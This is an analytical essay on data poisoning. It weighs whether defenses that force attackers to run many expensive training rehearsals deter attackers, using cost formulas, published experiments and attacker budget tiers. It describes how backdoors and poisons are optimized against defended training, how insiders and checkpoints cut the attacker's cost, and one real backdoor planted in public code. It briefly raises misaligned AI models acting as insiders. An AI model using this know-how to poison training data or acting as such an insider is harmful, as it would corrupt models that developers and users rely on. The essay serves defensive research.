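# Attacker compute budgets in data poisoning, and whether defenses that are expensive to break are worth having

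## Why preparing a poisoning attack can require many training runs

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes or adds training examples so that a machine learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers can do this because developers collect data from sources they do not control. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors. The party that trains the model is the victim, or the defender when it takes precautions. A training-time defense is a precaution that filters the data or alters the training itself.

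Attackers can break some of these defenses, but perhaps only by training the victim's model many times while they prepare the poison. People disagree about what such a defense is worth, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing why an attack can require so many training runs.

### A hidden behavior or a worse model

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in which a victim finetunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The attacker has added a few examples to that dataset in which the prompt contains the phrase "Current year: 2024" and the answer is a refusal. The finetuned model refuses any request that contains the phrase and answers everything else normally. Researchers call the hidden behavior a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test cases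 on which the model does what the attacker wanted, which here is the share of prompts with the trigger that it refuses.

Other attackers only want the model to perform badly. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) altered 1,000 of the 40,000 training images for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The classifier's accuracy on new images fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same rules.

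*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, contrasts two poisoning attacks on a model that reads street signs. One makes the model mistake stop signs in general for speed limit signs. The other preserves its overall accuracy but makes it misread one particular stop sign, or any stop sign that carries the trigger. A victim can notice lost accuracy before deployment, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, but a backdoor gives no such warning. To stay hidden, the attacker has to get the backdoor behavior and the ordinary performance right at the same time.

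### The two-level problem

The attacker chooses the poison, the victim's training turns the poisoned dataset into a model, and only the finished model shows whether the attack worked. In symbols, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{P:\,|P| \le k} \; S(\theta_P) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta_P = T(D \cup P).$$

$D$ is the clean training data and $P$ is the set of poisoned examples. (If the attacker alters existing examples, $P$ replaces them.) The poison budget $k$ is the most examples the attacker may add or change. $T$ is the victim's training procedure, which takes a dataset and returns a model, and $\theta_P$ is that model's parameters. The attacker's score $S$ is the attack success rate for a backdoor, usually with a penalty for lost accuracy on ordinary inputs. For an attack on general accuracy, $S$ is the error rate.

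In the standard formulation, $T$ is also an optimization, which searches for the parameters with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its examples. The problem is called "bilevel" because one optimization sits inside another. Cinà and colleagues write accuracy-lowering, targeted and backdoor attacks in this form, changing only the outer goal. Here $T$ stands for the whole training procedure, because a defended victim may also discard examples or add noise.

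The difficult step for the attacker is computing $\theta_P$ from $P$. No general formula exactly predicts the finished model for a large neural network, so testing a candidate poison exactly requires running the training. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) state in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that the attacker must therefore retrain the model for every candidate.

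The success of a poisoning attack can depend heavily on which examples carry the poison. Muhamed and colleagues varied only that choice, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three backdoor settings, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. An attacker who wants a rate near the top of that range has to search for a good set of examples. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900, while a practical budget may cover only a few hundred complete training runs.

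One run per candidate is probably a slight undercount, because training is partly random. In one check, the same team doubled the clean data and kept the poison fixed. The attack success rate was 0% when every update used the whole dataset, but some runs reached 71% when updates used small random batches, as is usual in practice. A careful attacker would therefore want to test each candidate in several runs.

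Some poisoning attacks don't require rehearsal. Cinà and colleagues note that attacks with a fixed trigger need little computation but are somewhat less effective and stealthy. Some heuristic attacks also skip the inner level of the optimization. Gulciftci and Gursoy studied one of these, Beta Poisoning, and found that its poisoned examples cluster recognizably; two simple filters detected them without error on two image datasets. Those filters were tested against the attack as published, though. An attacker who knew about them would presumably try to spread the examples out, which would take repeated training runs.

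### Rehearsing with the defense switched on

A training-time defense replaces $T$ with a different procedure, $T_d$. Poison that the attacker tuned for $T$ may have little effect under $T_d$, so an attacker who wants to test it reliably has to run $T_d$.

Geiping and colleagues developed a defense that generates poisons during training and teaches the model to resist them. Attackers who prepared on a model trained without this defense computed the wrong changes to the data. In the best attack the team found, the attacker retrained their own model with exactly the same defense and settings. The team notes that most changes to the training procedure, even a new learning rate, would disrupt an unprepared attacker in this way. Stopping an attack designed for an undefended model is therefore weak evidence that a defense works. The informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with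 knowledge of the defense it faces.

Attacks on finished models, which alter inputs rather than training data, offer a limited analogy for poisoning. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attacks prepared on defended and undefended stand-in models. On CIFAR-10, attacks from even the weakest defended stand-in lowered a defended target's accuracy by an average of 4.61 points more than attacks from an undefended one. Against undefended targets, attacks from undefended stand-ins lowered accuracy by about 49 points more than attacks from defended ones. With a few exceptions, attacks worked better when the stand-in and target were either both defended or both undefended.

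Engstrom and colleagues had to modify the training procedure to make their optimization work, and then tested the same poisoned images on the standard procedure. Accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a somewhat smaller drop than with the modified procedure. No defense was involved, so this does not contradict Geiping and colleagues, but it does suggest that the need to rehearse on the victim's actual training procedure is a matter of degree. A victim-scale run is a complete run as large as the victim's own, with the defense on. Attackers would much rather use surrogate runs, on stand-ins that need less compute, but how far those can replace victim-scale runs is an empirical question.

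### What the attack costs

The bill has two parts:

$$C_{\text{attack}} = N \times C_{\text{run}} + C_{\text{opt}}$$

$N$ is the number of rehearsal runs, $C_{\text{run}}$ is the compute for one defended run, and $C_{\text{opt}}$ is all the compute the attacker uses between runs to optimize the poison, that is, to decide what to try next.

Suppose an undefended training run takes 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) and the defense adds 500, so $C_{\text{run}}$ is 1,500. An attacker who needs 200 rehearsals uses 300,000 GPU-hours on them. Optimizing the poison takes another 20,000, for a total of 320,000. At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the attack costs 640,000 dollars, while the victim's defended run costs 3,000 dollars. The defense adds 500 GPU-hours to the victim's compute but 100,000 to the attacker's, because the attacker has to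 include the defense in every rehearsal.

All of these inputs are invented, and the estimate is only as good as $N$. The size of the second term also depends on the attacker's method. It is modest in the search method of Muhamed and colleagues, because a small text model scores half a million candidate sets per round and real training runs check ten of them. Engstrom and colleagues instead compute an exact gradient through the whole of training, which gives the direction in which to change every poisoned example. Their algorithm needs $1 + \log_k(T)$ runs' worth of training for each gradient, where $T$ is now the number of training steps and $k$ is a constant the user picks to trade memory against time. With 1,000 steps and $k = 10$, that makes four runs, one of which is the rehearsal itself. If the attacker computed such a gradient for each of the 200 rehearsals, $C_{\text{opt}}$ would rise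 from 20,000 to 900,000 GPU-hours and far exceed the first term. That figure excludes the extra work of differentiating through each training step.

The attacker's compute budget is the upper limit on $C_{\text{attack}}$, and it depends on money and hardware. The poison budget is a separate limit that depends on access to the victim's data, so an attacker can have a large budget of one kind and a small budget of the other. More computation can strengthen an attack without adding poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues tested a small version of the refusal attack with only four poisoned examples. Sets of four chosen at random had an average attack success rate of 4%. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%, and their search method reached 72% with the same number of runs.

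The two budgets also grow differently as models get larger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a language model, 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data. A huge dataset is therefore poor protection against an attacker who can plant a few hundred documents. But if that attacker also has to rehearse at full scale, the compute required grows with the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so one run of the largest model takes at least 400 times as much compute as one run of the smallest.

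### The work factor, and what the attacker knows

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the work factor, which compares the work needed to get past a protection with a potential attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities. That might be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second.

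They also warned that the principle, which comes from physical security, applies only imperfectly to computers. Many computer protections do not allow the kind of calculation used for passwords, because defeating them by trying every possibility may be logically impossible. The intruder instead waits for a hardware failure or looks for a mistake in the implementation, and how long that takes is very hard to estimate reliably.

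For a given poisoning method, anyone can use a formula to calculate the compute an attack needs, much as they can for guessing a password. But the number of training runs in that formula, $N$, comes from attacks that people have tried, and a cleverer method might need fewer. A measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on the compute needed by the least demanding attack. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, reviewed how Saltzer and Schroeder's security principles apply to machine learning and found that most recent research didn't consider how much work an attack takes. Papernot attributed this to the popularity of image classifiers, whose inputs an attacker can often alter almost instantly. An attack that requires retraining a model takes longer to prepare.

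Even when a threat model limits an attacker's compute, security researchers traditionally assume the attacker knows how the defense works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Saltzer and Schroeder included "open design" among their principles, confining secrecy to keys and passwords. In machine learning, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tells researchers to assume an adversary with complete knowledge of how the defense works. The defender's fresh random choices can stay secret, provided the attacker knows how the defender draws them. Geiping and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions for poisoning. Their attacker knows the architecture, the training settings and the defense, but cannot see or influence the random starting point or the order of the data.

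Not everyone has accepted this. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves recorded the view, common among people used to military security, that keeping a design secret makes a system harder to break into. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) disputes that view with a game-theoretic model in which hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems take more effort to examine. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to make that effort. With enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result assumes that well-meaning hackers get the flaws they find fixed, which may be harder for a weakness in a training method than for a software bug. But the case for assuming that attackers know the design doesn't depend on this theorem, because secrets leak and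 a defender cannot tell when one has.

In the cost formula, the attacker may therefore run $T_d$ as often as the compute budget allows, and the defender doesn't count the runs an attacker would waste guessing which defense is in place. An attacker can have full knowledge but limited compute, and the dispute is about this kind of attacker. One side holds that a defense that takes many victim-scale runs to break is useful because most attackers cannot pay for them. The other replies that states can pay, and that insiders, who have authorized access to the victim's data, code or computers, may not need to.

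## The case that an expensive attack is a smaller threat

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that cost is the main thing that holds attackers back. A common assumption in computer security is that an attacker keeps trying until something works. Taken literally, this makes any breakable defense worthless, even one that blocks every attack but one. Herley argues that the assumption cannot describe the internet's two billion users, because there are nowhere near two billion attackers. Most users ignore most security advice and still rarely come to harm.

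An attacker who wants money has a reason to act only if

$$p \times V > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds, $V$ is what success is worth to the attacker, and $C$ is the total cost. For a poisoning attack, $C$ includes the computing bill $C_{\text{attack}}$, but also the work of getting the poison into the victim's data, the risk of punishment, and whatever it takes to turn a backdoor into money. That last item can be the hardest. Herley mentions a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only 2.7 million dollars.

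A defense can therefore help without lowering $p$. If it raises $C$ far enough, the attack will cost some attackers more than they would gain, and others won't be able to afford it. Schechter and Smith (2016) use this reasoning in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* to decide when a system is secure enough, which is when breaking it costs more than a thief can gain. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Risk Under Pressure*, but about prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards rather than about poisoning.

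Some evidence suggests that attackers behave this way. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams assumed that developing a new software exploit has a large fixed cost. They predicted that people who attack many machines at once would mostly use one vulnerability per software version, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on real mass attacks confirmed all three predictions. Poisoning one developer's model is a different kind of crime, so this supports the general idea more than any particular estimate.

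### An invented population of attackers

Suppose 1,000 people and organizations want to poison a particular model. Every number in this example is invented. A simple attack on the undefended model costs $5,000 and succeeds 80% of the time. With the defense on, the attack costs $640,000, as in the earlier example, and succeeds 50% of the time.

| Group | Number | Value of success (dollars) | Budget (dollars) | Attack the undefended model? | Attack the defended model? |
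|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 900 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Yes | No, they can't pay |
| Criminal groups | 90 | 500,000 | 1 million | Yes | No, it doesn't pay |
| Commercial rivals | 9 | 2 million | 5 million | Yes | Yes |
| State agency | 1 | 50 million | No practical limit | Yes | Yes |

The criminal groups could afford the attack on the defended model, but they would spend $640,000 for an expected gain of $250,000. The defense cuts the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10, even though anyone with enough money can still break it.

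Counting attackers overstates the defense's benefit, however, because the attackers who remain are the ones with the most to gain. If the victim loses as much as the attacker gains, the expected loss falls from about 105 million dollars to 34 million, a reduction of two thirds rather than 99%. The state agency accounts for 25 million of the remaining loss. Part of the reduction comes from the lower success rate. If attackers who paid still succeeded 80% of the time, the expected loss would be about 54 million, so the higher cost alone removes roughly half of the original loss in this example.

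The benefit also disappears in steps as the attack gets cheaper. If someone found a method that cost 200,000 dollars instead of 640,000, the attack would again be profitable for all 90 criminal groups, and the number of attackers would rise from 10 to 100.

Reusing the poison can also make an expensive attack worthwhile. Schechter and Smith warn that an organization isn't safe just because breaking its system costs more than a thief could take from it, since a thief can use the same exploit on everyone who runs the same system. A criminal group that could use one set of poisoned examples against three equally valuable victims would expect to gain 750,000 dollars, more than the attack costs. The three victims would have to collect the same data and train in much the same way, so the cost argument is stronger when developers' training procedures differ. Reuse also risks exposing the exploit.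 In Schechter and Smith's model of a thief who robs one victim after another, doubling the chance of exposure with each theft halves the exploit's value.

### A defense that changes what the attacker must rehearse

The defense that Geiping and colleagues published in 2021 adapts adversarial training, a method for protecting finished models against altered inputs. Ordinarily, the training program alters images to fool the current model, then trains the model to label them correctly. Geiping and colleagues had the program make poisoned images instead.

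They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker and the defender both alter the same images:

$$\max_{\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,\,y_t)} \left[ \min_{x_p} \; L\big(x_t, y_t, \theta(x_p + \Delta)\big) \right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the target, the image the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and $y_t$ is the wrong label. The attacker chooses the poisoned images $x_p$ so that the trained model, with parameters $\theta$, has a low loss $L$ on the wrong label. The defender makes small changes $\Delta$ to raise that loss. The defender doesn't know the real target, so the formula averages over stand-in targets from the training data.

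Solving this exactly would be far too slow. The training program approximates it one small batch of images at a time:

1. It assigns images at random to a "poison" group, each with a 75% chance in the main experiments, and uses the rest as stand-in targets.
2. It gives the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. It runs a short poisoning attack on the model in its current state. The attack changes the poison group slightly, so that learning from it would push the model toward the wrong label.
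4. It puts the two groups back together with their original labels and updates the model on them.

The program repeats this until training ends. In the main version, the attack in the third step is gradient matching, which alters images so that training on them changes the model in nearly the same way as training on the target with the wrong label would. The published attack uses 250 optimization steps, while the defense uses only five to save time. The defender's compensating advantage is that the program attacks the exact model being trained, while a real attacker has to work on a surrogate.

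The attack's dependence on that surrogate also explains why retraining it with the defense on was the best adaptive attack the team found. Gradient matching relies on an estimate of how the victim's model will respond to each image during training, while other attacks rely on the model's features, its internal description of an image. The defense changes both the responses and the features. The team also tried running the defense's poison-making step while optimizing the attacker's poison, but the extra randomness made the optimization harder and the attack weaker.

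Some attacks may not need a defended surrogate, though. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports two exceptions to the usual pattern in its experiments on already trained models. The BIA and SSAH attacks did better against defended ImageNet models when the attacker had prepared on an undefended surrogate. If some poisoning attacks behaved the same way, attackers using them could avoid spending compute on preparing with the defense on.

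### What the experiments found

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials for most of their results. Each trial had its own randomly chosen target image, wrong label, set of images to poison and starting point for training. In the two main tests, the attacker could alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A trial succeeded only if the model gave the target the attacker's chosen label.

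In the from-scratch setting, the victim trains a new model on the poisoned data. In the transfer setting, the victim keeps an existing model's features and retrains only the last layer, and the attacker knows that model exactly. The transfer attack in the table is Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in the model's feature space.

| Attack and setting | Measure | Undefended | Defended |
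|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | Attack success rate | 90% | 0% |
| | Accuracy on ordinary images | 92.01% | 88.32% |
| | Training time (h:min:s) | 0:15:48 | 4:13:51 |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer | Attack success rate | 100% | 10% |
| | Accuracy on ordinary images | 91.97% | 88.64% |
| | Training time (h:min:s) | 0:08:04 | 0:39:53 |

These are large effects, but 20 trials are too few to estimate a low success rate precisely. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail in all 20 about one time in twenty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that some images are much easier to poison than others, and they could sort images by vulnerability from how a model learned them in clean training. An attacker who can choose among several targets might therefore do better than the average over random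 targets, so the inequality should use the success rate for the chosen target.

For the Bullseye result in the table, the defender had trained against Bullseye itself. When the defender trained against gradient matching instead, Bullseye failed in every transfer trial, so the protection carried over to an attack the model had not seen. Protection was weaker against an older attack, Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 90% to 40%. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the defense. With 50% of each batch in the poison group instead of 75%, Bullseye succeeded in 70% of transfer trials, and with 25% it succeeded in 90%.

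Two simple filters did better than the new defense in that transfer test. One, which checks the model's features for a statistical signature of poison, stopped every attack, kept accuracy at 92.09% and took 9 minutes and 10 seconds. The team gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also point out that an attacker can design poison to look normal by whatever measure a filter uses. But a developer who expected only unprepared attackers would have had little reason to choose the slower defense, since its advantage, if any, is against attackers who adapt.

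The adaptive attacker in the from-scratch experiments had a small compute budget. Each attack took one defended surrogate run of a little over four hours on a single graphics processor, then about five minutes to make the poison, so in the cost formula $N$ was 1 and $C_{\text{opt}}$ was close to zero. The experiments show that the defense made $p$ very low for an attacker limited to one surrogate run. They don't show how many runs it would take to bring $p$ back up, and the deterrence argument depends on that number.

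The defense would not have priced anyone out at this scale either. At two dollars per GPU-hour, 200 rehearsals would cost about 1,700 dollars with the defense on and about 100 dollars without it. The defense makes the rehearsals sixteen times as expensive, but a hobbyist could still afford them. Cost can deter attackers only when the victim's model is expensive to train.

### Later tests of the same defense

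Other researchers have since confirmed that the defense works against ready-made poison and that it is slow. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tested it on published datasets already poisoned by gradient matching, with smaller changes to each image. The attack success rate fell from 25% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 92.48% to 87.97%. Training took 2 hours and 26 minutes instead of 15 minutes. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, a weaker setting of the defense stopped Bullseye completely but lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5% and took seven hours instead of one. Because the poison in these tests was ready-made, no attacker had tuned it against the defense.

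*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) describes the defense as too slow for a standard training run of 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Geiping and colleagues had used 40. Training length also affects security. Gradient matching succeeded against undefended models 45% of the time at 200 epochs, compared with 25% at 40, so a result at 40 epochs may overstate the protection in a longer run. The paper's test of the defense at 80 epochs was encouraging, with an attack success rate of 0% and an accuracy of 91.29%. But training took four and a half hours, and the paper's own defense, which adds specially chosen noise and random noise to every image, achieved about the same results in 37 minutes.

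They also argued that adapting to their defense would be "computationally prohibitive", partly because the number of possible noise patterns is astronomical. But that number doesn't measure how much compute an attacker needs, because the poison only has to survive typical patterns, and the attacker can draw samples to practice on. When the researchers tried this with a backdoor attack, its success rate against their defense rose from about 22% to 31%. Each figure was uncertain by eight or nine points, so the rise may be chance. The test is modest evidence that adapting is difficult, but it doesn't establish how much compute a determined attacker would need.

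Another concern is that a model trained against one attack will resist only that attack. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) raises this concern about the Geiping defense, but its comparison uses ordinary adversarial training, so it doesn't test the point. The defense's original experiments gave mixed results. Training against gradient matching protected against several other attacks that make faint changes to images. For backdoors triggered by a visible patch, protection depended on the patches used in training. Training with patches of random noise cut the success of a noise-patch trigger from 70% to 30%, but cut that of a Firefox-logo trigger only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches taken from other training images held both triggers to about 26%.

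Attack methods have improved too. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) modified gradient matching so that the poison would still work if the victim's model differed somewhat from the surrogate. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and pixel changes of up to 8, the success rate against undefended models rose from 35% to 48%. The usual way to get this reliability is to prepare the poison on several surrogates, and the new method did about as well in much less time. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presented poison designed specifically for victims who use ordinary adversarial training. Neither result breaks the Geiping defense, but both are reasons not to treat the best attack of 2021 as the best possible.

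### Why training another model is no substitute

Researchers have made the same argument about the compute needed for malicious finetuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) consider language models whose parameters anyone can download. A few steps of finetuning are enough to remove ordinary safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Their method simulates this tampering during training to make the safeguards harder to remove. They assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the model's pretraining compute, because at that point the attacker could train a new model without any safeguards.

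This puts a ceiling on the cost that such a defense can usefully impose. If removing the safeguards costs $C_{\text{remove}}$ and training a comparable model from scratch costs $C_{\text{scratch}}$, the attacker pays whichever is lower:

$$\min(C_{\text{remove}}, \; C_{\text{scratch}}).$$

For a model that costs 10 million dollars to train, raising the cost of removal from 1 million to 8 million could deter someone, but raising it from 10 million to 50 million would add no further deterrence.

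By contrast, a poisoner who wants other people's cars to misread a stop sign gains nothing by training a faulty sign reader at home. The attack is valuable only if it changes the model that the victim will use, so $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is not part of the comparison. Poisoning a model can therefore cost many times as much as training it, and in the invented example it costs more than 200 times as much as the victim's defended run. If the attacker only wanted a similar model without safeguards, no defense could raise the cost above the 2,000 dollars of an undefended run.

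However, training another model can be a substitute when victims build on models they download, because an attacker might publish a backdoored model and hope that the victim adopts it. More generally, an attacker could corrupt the victim's model in other ways, such as bribing an employee or breaking into the computers that store the training data. If one of these is cheaper than the rehearsals, the attacker needs to spend only that much. So the cost of the attack has a ceiling as well, but it depends on how well the victim protects its staff, data and computers, not on the cost of training a model.

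## The case that states and insiders are not stopped by cost

Researchers who test machine learning defenses usually give a defense no credit for using up an attacker's computing time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, wrote that artificially limiting an adversary's computing power is not meaningful. If two defenses hold up equally well, but an attack takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, they don't count the second as more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* likewise tells evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends whatever time the best attack requires.

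Athalye and Carlini had seen designers overestimate how much computation an attack would need. When Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a major 2018 conference, they broke six completely and one partially. One of the broken defenses resized and padded every image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack that allowed for many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimized their attack over the whole range of random choices, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The designers of another defense had dismissed an attack on their full system partly because of the computation it would need. Approximating the compute-heavy step took little computation and brought accuracy down to 9%.

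But both papers are about attacks on finished models, where another attempt takes very little compute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 optimization steps but not 1,000. A training run takes far more. Geiping and colleagues trained for 40 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so a single run processed images two million times. That is roughly as much computation as 2,000 attacks of 1,000 steps each on a finished model, not counting the computation the defense adds. Plenty of attackers could afford 100 training runs but not 1,000, and that limit isn't artificial, because it comes from the price of hardware.

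The norm is still a good reason to distrust a designer's estimate of what an attack costs, but it doesn't establish that cost is irrelevant to poisoning. To establish that, critics of expensive-to-break defenses have to show that the attackers who matter most can pay for the attack or can succeed without paying.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden tampering with advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give some support to the view that these attackers are states and insiders. They consider states the most likely to attempt such an attack and insiders moderately likely. They leave criminal groups off their list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better. If they are right, many of the criminals whom the deterrence inequality rules out would not have attacked anyway, so the defense prevents less harm than a count of deterred attackers suggests.

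The same report includes a counterexample. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by planting text in public code repositories. Individuals without a state's resources evidently do attack when it takes little money or compute, so a defense that takes much more to break could deter some of them.

### Which attackers can pay for the runs

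*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, sorts attackers into five tiers, each with a budget. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tiers and budgets. Both reports are about theft rather than poisoning, but the tiers are a reasonable guide to what different attackers can spend.

| Tier | Typical attacker | People and time | Maximum budget |
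|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

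Insiders are also in the third tier, though they have much more access than a syndicate and far less money. The budgets cover a whole operation, so assuming that all of the money goes to compute overestimates the attacker's compute budget.

The comparison also requires the price of a training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, cost $490 million to train. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the Chinese company MiniMax spent about $18 million on compute for Hailuo 02, a mid-sized model that generates video. Their range is $5 million to $51 million.

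Their conversion from computation to dollars also gives a price for a small finetuning run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Finetuning a model with eight billion parameters on 500 million tokens therefore takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

The run takes about 27 hours on a graphics processor with a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, running at a quarter of that speed. At two dollars an hour, it costs $54. With other plausible speeds and rental prices, it costs from about $30 to $135.

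The next table multiplies these prices by the number of rehearsals and lists the tiers whose budgets cover the total.

| Victim's training run | One run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small finetuning run | $54 | $540 (tiers 1–5) | $5,400 (tiers 2–5) | $54,000 (tiers 3–5) |
| Mid-sized model (Hailuo 02) | $18 million | $180 million (tier 5) | $1.8 billion (none) | $18 billion (none) |
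| Frontier model (Grok 4) | $490 million | $4.9 billion (none) | $49 billion (none) | $490 billion (none) |

These totals leave out the defense overhead and the cost of optimizing the poison between runs. A defense that made each run 50% more expensive would not change which tiers of attacker can pay. The totals also assume runs as large as the victim's, and an attacker who could rely on smaller surrogate runs would pay less.

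Cost gives a small finetuning run very little protection, because states and criminals can easily afford to rehearse against it and even an amateur can pay for ten attempts. Only a top-priority state operation can afford to rehearse against the mid-sized model, and at the central estimate it can pay for only ten runs. At the low estimate of $5 million per run, the same budget would cover 100 runs, for a total of $500 million. Even ten runs against the frontier model would cost almost five times the largest budget.

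A defense therefore stops criminals but not states only within a certain price range. If an attack takes 100 rehearsals, the criminal syndicate can pay up to $10,000 per run, a standard state operation up to $100,000, and a top-priority one up to $10 million. If the attack takes 1,000 rehearsals, all three limits are ten times lower.

RAND's tiers describe the budgets of hacking operations, and a state could spend more than that if it badly wanted to poison one model. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Ten training runs the size of Grok 4's would cost about half of that, which a rich state could afford. A hundred would cost more than Anthropic would spend in a year at that rate, and a thousand would cost more than it would spend in twelve years.

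States may also pay less than the market price. RAND warns that estimates of an attack's full cost overstate what a state pays, because states build hacking tools once and use them many times. This applies only partly to compute, since nobody can reuse a GPU-hour. A state that already owned a large data center would still have to pay for electricity and postpone other work. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours and assumes a price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million. Counting electricity alone, ten such runs would fit the top-priority budget, but 100 would not. To finish ten runs within a year, the state would also need about 280,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors running constantly.

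Few states are in that position. RAND cites a 2020 American military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and an alleged North Korean budget of $400 million to $800 million. Ten rehearsals on the mid-sized model would cost between a fifth and a half of the North Korean budget.

Frontier models are also getting more expensive to train. Epoch AI found that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. But a model of any fixed size gets cheaper to train as compute prices fall.

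### What access does to the price

Insiders are a stronger case for the critics, because they can use access instead of money. The US government defines insider risk as the threat that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models inside an organization can pose the same risk.

Insiders differ in how useful their access is. Someone who labels data for an outside contractor can slip in poisoned examples, but may know nothing about the defense and can't afford to rehearse the attack any more than a hobbyist can. A foreign intelligence agency has the money but may have no access. Banerjee and Aarne note that the state and insider categories overlap when an agency recruits an employee.

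The usual cost estimate assumes that the attacker knows the defense, but a real outsider may have to guess. Banerjee and Aarne describe outsiders' attempts to poison pretraining data as "spray and pray", because outsiders can't control whether their text gets through the filters or ends up in the training set. An insider who knows the training recipe can study the filters and write poison to pass them. If a filter works on the data alone, the insider can test the poison against it without training a model.

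Suppose an outsider tests 40 candidate poisons five times each to allow for luck, which takes 200 runs. An insider who knew the order of the data and the victim's random starting point could test each candidate once, in 40 runs. The reduction would probably be smaller for a very large model, because it is hard to repeat a run exactly across thousands of processors.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the poison enters the data only in the last tenth of a run, an attacker with a checkpoint from that point can skip the first nine tenths when rehearsing the attack. A rehearsal on a model like Grok 4 then costs about $49 million instead of $490 million. The top-priority state budget could cover ten of these rehearsals, but not even three from scratch. The attacker would need to get the checkpoint early enough to use it, and would need a way to get poison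 into the late data.

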